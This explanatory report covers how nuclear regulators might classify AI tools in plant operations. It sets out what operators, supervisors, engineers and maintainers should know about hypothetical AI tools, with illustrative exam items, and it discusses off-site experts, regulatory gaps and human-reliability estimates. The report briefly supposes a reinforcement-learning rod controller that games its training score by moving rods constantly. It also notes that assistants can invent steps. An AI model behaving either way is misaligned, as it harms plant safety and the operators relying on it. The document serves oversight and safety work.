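CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC offer a rough way to judge how much scrutiny a component needs. Their model sorts AI systems into four regions by the significance of a failure and the AI's degree of autonomy. The regulators supply the examples for regions 3 and 4 below, and the other two are illustrations.

| | A person can check the output before anyone acts on it | Little or no opportunity to check in time |
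|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region 1: searching old maintenance records | Region 2: adjusting the ventilation in an office building |
| Failure could significantly affect safety | Region 3: helping to design or maintain safety systems | Region 4: AI-optimized control and protection |

The model does not measure risk, and the regulators warn that a tool can look harmless when it isn't. In their example, an AI system recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, which trips the reactor and puts unnecessary demands on its safety systems.

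The model also doesn't specify what operators should know, but the autonomy axis suggests what to emphasize. On the left of the axis, operators have time to check the AI, so they need to know how to do so and when it tends to be wrong. On the right, they need to know how to stop it and run the plant without it. In region 4, training alone is not enough because the crew may have no time to apply it.

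The same product can belong to different regions. A document assistant is in region 1 when an engineer searches for past events, but in region 3 when a supervisor uses its answer to decide whether safety equipment is operable. A diagnostic aid for abnormal events is in region 3 as long as the crew has time to check it, but effectively moves to region 4 when the event is too fast for that. A controller that adjusts reactor power belongs in region 4 unless limiters and an independent protection system keep the consequences small, in which case region 2 is reasonable.

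### Three draft requirements

The drafts below are illustrations for imaginary products, not regulatory requirements. They assume models too large for operators to learn. If the diagnostic aid were a small decision tree, its questions could go in the operator's row.

#### A document assistant

This assistant answers questions from the plant's procedures, technical specifications and event records, with a link to each source.

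| Role | What the person should know | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | That an answer may contain a step or number that doesn't exist, and how to check the source, its revision and the unit it covers | A wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one |
| Control room supervisor | Which decisions must rest on the approved document and never on a summary | The supervisor selects procedures and applies operating limits, where an error would matter most |
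| On-call engineer | Which collections the assistant searches and which it lacks | An empty search result may mean only that the record is somewhere else |
| AI's maintainers | Error rates by type of question, how the search and language model work, and when the documents were last updated | They have to find the cause of repeated errors and remove superseded documents |

Two sample examination items:

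1. *You are on Unit 2. The assistant says that an emergency pump may be out of service for 72 hours and links to the Unit 1 specifications. What do you do before reporting the limit?* The applicant should open the current Unit 2 specification and read the limit there. This tests whether the applicant checks that a genuine source applies.
2. *A search for past failures of a valve finds nothing. What can you conclude?* Only that the assistant found no record. The item tests whether the applicant would mistake a failed search for a good operating history.

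#### A diagnostic aid for abnormal events

The training data for the aid in the Part 53 example came from a simulator running at 50 to 100 percent power, with no more than one failed sensor.

| Role | What the person should know | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The aid's inputs, its training range, the faults it often misses or confuses, and which other instruments can check it | Otherwise the operator might "confirm" a diagnosis with the same faulty meter that produced it |
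| Control room supervisor | When to follow the symptom-based procedures whatever the aid recommends | A wrong diagnosis does most of its harm through the choice of procedure |
| On-call engineer | How strongly each input usually affects the output, and how the aid behaved in tests with bad signals | The crew will probably call when the aid and the instruments disagree |
| AI's maintainers | The model's structure, alarm thresholds, full test results, signs of drift and differences between versions | They decide when the aid is fit for use and must warn crews about new errors |

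Three sample examination items:

1. *The reactor is at 30 percent power and the aid reports a fault with 98 percent confidence. How much should the confidence score count?* Very little, because the plant is outside the training range. The applicant should diagnose the event from the instruments and procedures.
2. *The aid and a pressure gauge agree, but both use the same transmitter. Is the diagnosis confirmed?* No. The applicant should name an instrument with a separate transmitter.
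3. In the simulator, the instructor makes the aid give a plausible wrong diagnosis during a load rejection. To pass, the crew must keep checking the safety functions and find the contradiction in the plant readings. A written question could not show whether the crew would do this under pressure.

#### A controller that adjusts reactor power

This controller moves the control rods to reach the power level the operator sets. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning at power levels between 50 and 100 percent. A conventional limiter restricts how far and how fast the rods can move.

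| Role | What the person should know | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | What the controller can move, what correct movement looks like, how to tell when the limiter is active, and how to take over and hold power by hand | There may be no time to work out why the controller is wrong |
| Control room supervisor | When the controller may be in service, who covers the operator's other work after a takeover, and what must be true before the controller resumes | The supervisor assigns the work and would authorize the controller's return |
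| On-call engineer | How the reactor should respond to each rod movement, and which instruments the controller shares with the limiter | The engineer has to separate a controller error from a plant fault or a bad signal |
| AI's maintainers | What earned a high score in training, how the controller behaves near its limits, and what each update changed | A controller trained only to hold power steady might move the rods constantly and wear out their drives |

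Three sample examination items:

1. *The target is 90 percent, power is 84 percent and the rods are still moving in. What do you do first?* The applicant should switch to manual and confirm that the rods stop. If they don't, the applicant should trip the reactor. A correct answer doesn't require knowing why the controller failed.
2. In the simulator, the controller fails at 60 percent power while the turbine load is changing. The applicant must hold power close to the target by hand for ten minutes. This tests a skill that the controller has left the operator few chances to practice.
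3. For supervisors: *Power is steady in manual at 45 percent. Can the controller resume?* No, because 45 percent is below the training range. Even above 50 percent, the supervisor would need to know that someone had found and dealt with the cause of the error.

### When the expert is somewhere else

The drafts leave most knowledge of how the AI works to engineers and maintainers, who may be away from the plant when it makes a mistake. Part 53 already requires the staffing plan to describe how engineering expertise will be available to the shift in all plant conditions, in case the crew meets a situation that its procedures and training don't cover. The expert must be familiar with the plant and have a professional engineer's license or a degree in engineering, engineering technology or physical science.

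This requirement replaces the shift technical advisor. NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) explains that a senior operator on the crew or an engineer elsewhere may fill the role. An off-site engineer needs much the same displays or data as the crew, plus primary and backup communications that a single event is unlikely to disable. The NRC has previously accepted a response time of up to 10 minutes. Unless engineers also hold an operating role, they advise the crew and do not direct it or use the controls.

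The rule seems meant for situations like an unexplained AI error. But the minimum training in the guidance covers reactor theory, plant systems, procedures and accident analysis, not machine learning or the plant's own models. An engineer could meet every requirement and know no more about the diagnostic aid than the operators do.

A company could cover the AI in this engineer's training or make a second expert available, since the guidance allows several people to share the role. The NRC also describes a hypothetical new job for a specialist who troubleshoots the software behind new systems and takes control if they fail and the crew must use backups. This would put AI expertise closer to the reactor's controls, although only a suitably licensed person could handle them.

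Reaching an engineer outside the control room takes time. In the earlier steam generator example, where the level rose by 2 points a minute, the crew had 10 minutes between the alarm and the trip. If the engineer took 10 minutes to answer the phone, the reactor would trip before they could help. The NRC's response time covers only answering the call or arriving in the control room, not solving the problem.

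The engineer also hasn't seen what led up to the call. Displays can show the plant's readings, but they may not show that an operator has just changed the controller's target or that the supervisor already distrusts one of the meters. If the engineer's displays use the same bad signal as the AI, that signal could mislead the engineer too.

Most importantly, the crew has to know enough to recognize when to call an expert, because a crew that accepts a wrong diagnosis from the AI has no reason to ask for help. An expert on the phone therefore can't replace the operator's knowledge of the AI's inputs, training range and common errors. The expert can be much more useful after the crew has stopped the AI and stabilized the plant, when there is time to find the cause of the problem and decide whether the AI should resume.

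The NRC lets one engineer support several plants of similar design if the company has analyzed the workload. If plants share an AI expert in this way, the analysis should include the case where the same model fails at several plants at once.

### What the NRC's assessment found

Current rules offer little help with the AI-specific parts of this process. In an October 2024 assessment for the NRC, the Southwest Research Institute reached a generally favorable conclusion but identified 71 regulatory guides with potential gaps. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the institute sorted these guides into eight categories, the largest of which covers guides that assume people do periodic testing and monitoring.

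The last category is training and human factors. AI may change the operator's role, and the institute found it unclear whether training should then include only the controls that humans operate, and whether AI systems should have switches for handing control to an operator.

The first of those questions should be easy to answer for any plant that expects its operators to take over. If training covered only the controls that people normally use, operators would know least about the equipment they had to operate after an AI failure. A plant that never relies on its operators to take over could reasonably teach them less.

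The follow-up has paid little attention to this category. *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* (Lamb) lists it only as "miscellaneous topics". *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) summarizes the institute's six recommendations, none of which is specifically about training or human factors. Four call for guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design and AI computations. The other two are to study other federal agencies' work and to run a pilot program.

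An NRC working group considered nine ways to proceed. It preferred new guidance documents and put new regulations among the least desirable options. This makes sense because guidance is easier to revise as the technology changes, but until it is written, applicants have to guess what a complete submission looks like. Dennis acknowledges that this is difficult for reviewers too.

### Estimating how often people will miss an AI error

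If a safety case relies on operators to catch an AI's mistakes, analysts have to estimate how often the operators will miss them. Such estimates come from human reliability analysis, whose methods generally start with a standard error probability and adjust it for conditions such as training and interface quality (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024, *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*).

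In SPAR-H, a method developed at Idaho National Laboratory, the starting probability of a wrong diagnosis is 1 percent. A good interface halves it, while a misleading one multiplies it by 50. A diagnostic aid could be either, depending on whether it is right. Suppose it is wrong in 5 percent of events, and the other conditions are normal:

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 3%

On these numbers, an aid that is right 95 percent of the time would still triple the crew's chance of a wrong diagnosis, to 3 percent. It would have to be wrong in fewer than about 1 percent of events to reduce that chance below what it is without the aid. The 3 percent is not a literal estimate, because the multipliers were not set with AI in mind. But an analyst who rated the aid simply as a good interface would get 0.5 percent and miss the problem.

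Skogstad and colleagues suggest that analysts can partly account for AI through existing factors for training, complexity and software, but that new factors designed for AI would be better. They also point out that the probability may change as people come to rely on the system. A crew that checked every diagnosis in the first year may check very few in the third, which would make an estimate from the time of installation too optimistic. The estimate would go out of date even sooner if the model keeps learning.

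### International work since 2024

The most relevant recent international work is the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's regulatory laboratory, whose mock safety case for AI monitoring was discussed earlier. The laboratory built on a 2024 pilot supported by EPRI, the Canadian Nuclear Society and an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) initiative, according to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*.

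Participants concluded that explainability alone is not enough when an AI failure could have serious safety consequences. Nuclear News reports that they favored strict boundaries to keep an AI application within the conditions it was trained on, and suggested checking its output against rules or physics models. They also worried that access to real-time data might shift legal responsibility.

The NRC still exchanges technical information through the IAEA and works with the Canadian and UK regulators. Its newer project with France and Germany covers the use of language-processing tools in regulators' own work, such as classifying event reports. IEC's *Nuclear facilities instrumentation and control and electrical power systems artificial intelligence applications* proposes a structure for a future series of equipment standards on nuclear AI and a working group to coordinate it.

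The laboratory's participants said that nuclear workers must gain expertise in any AI tools their plants adopt, which leaves open how much expertise each job needs. They recommended that a group develop technical guidance, which could cover subjects such as safety limits, explainability, uncertainty and validation. Worked examples of what each crew member should know would also be useful.
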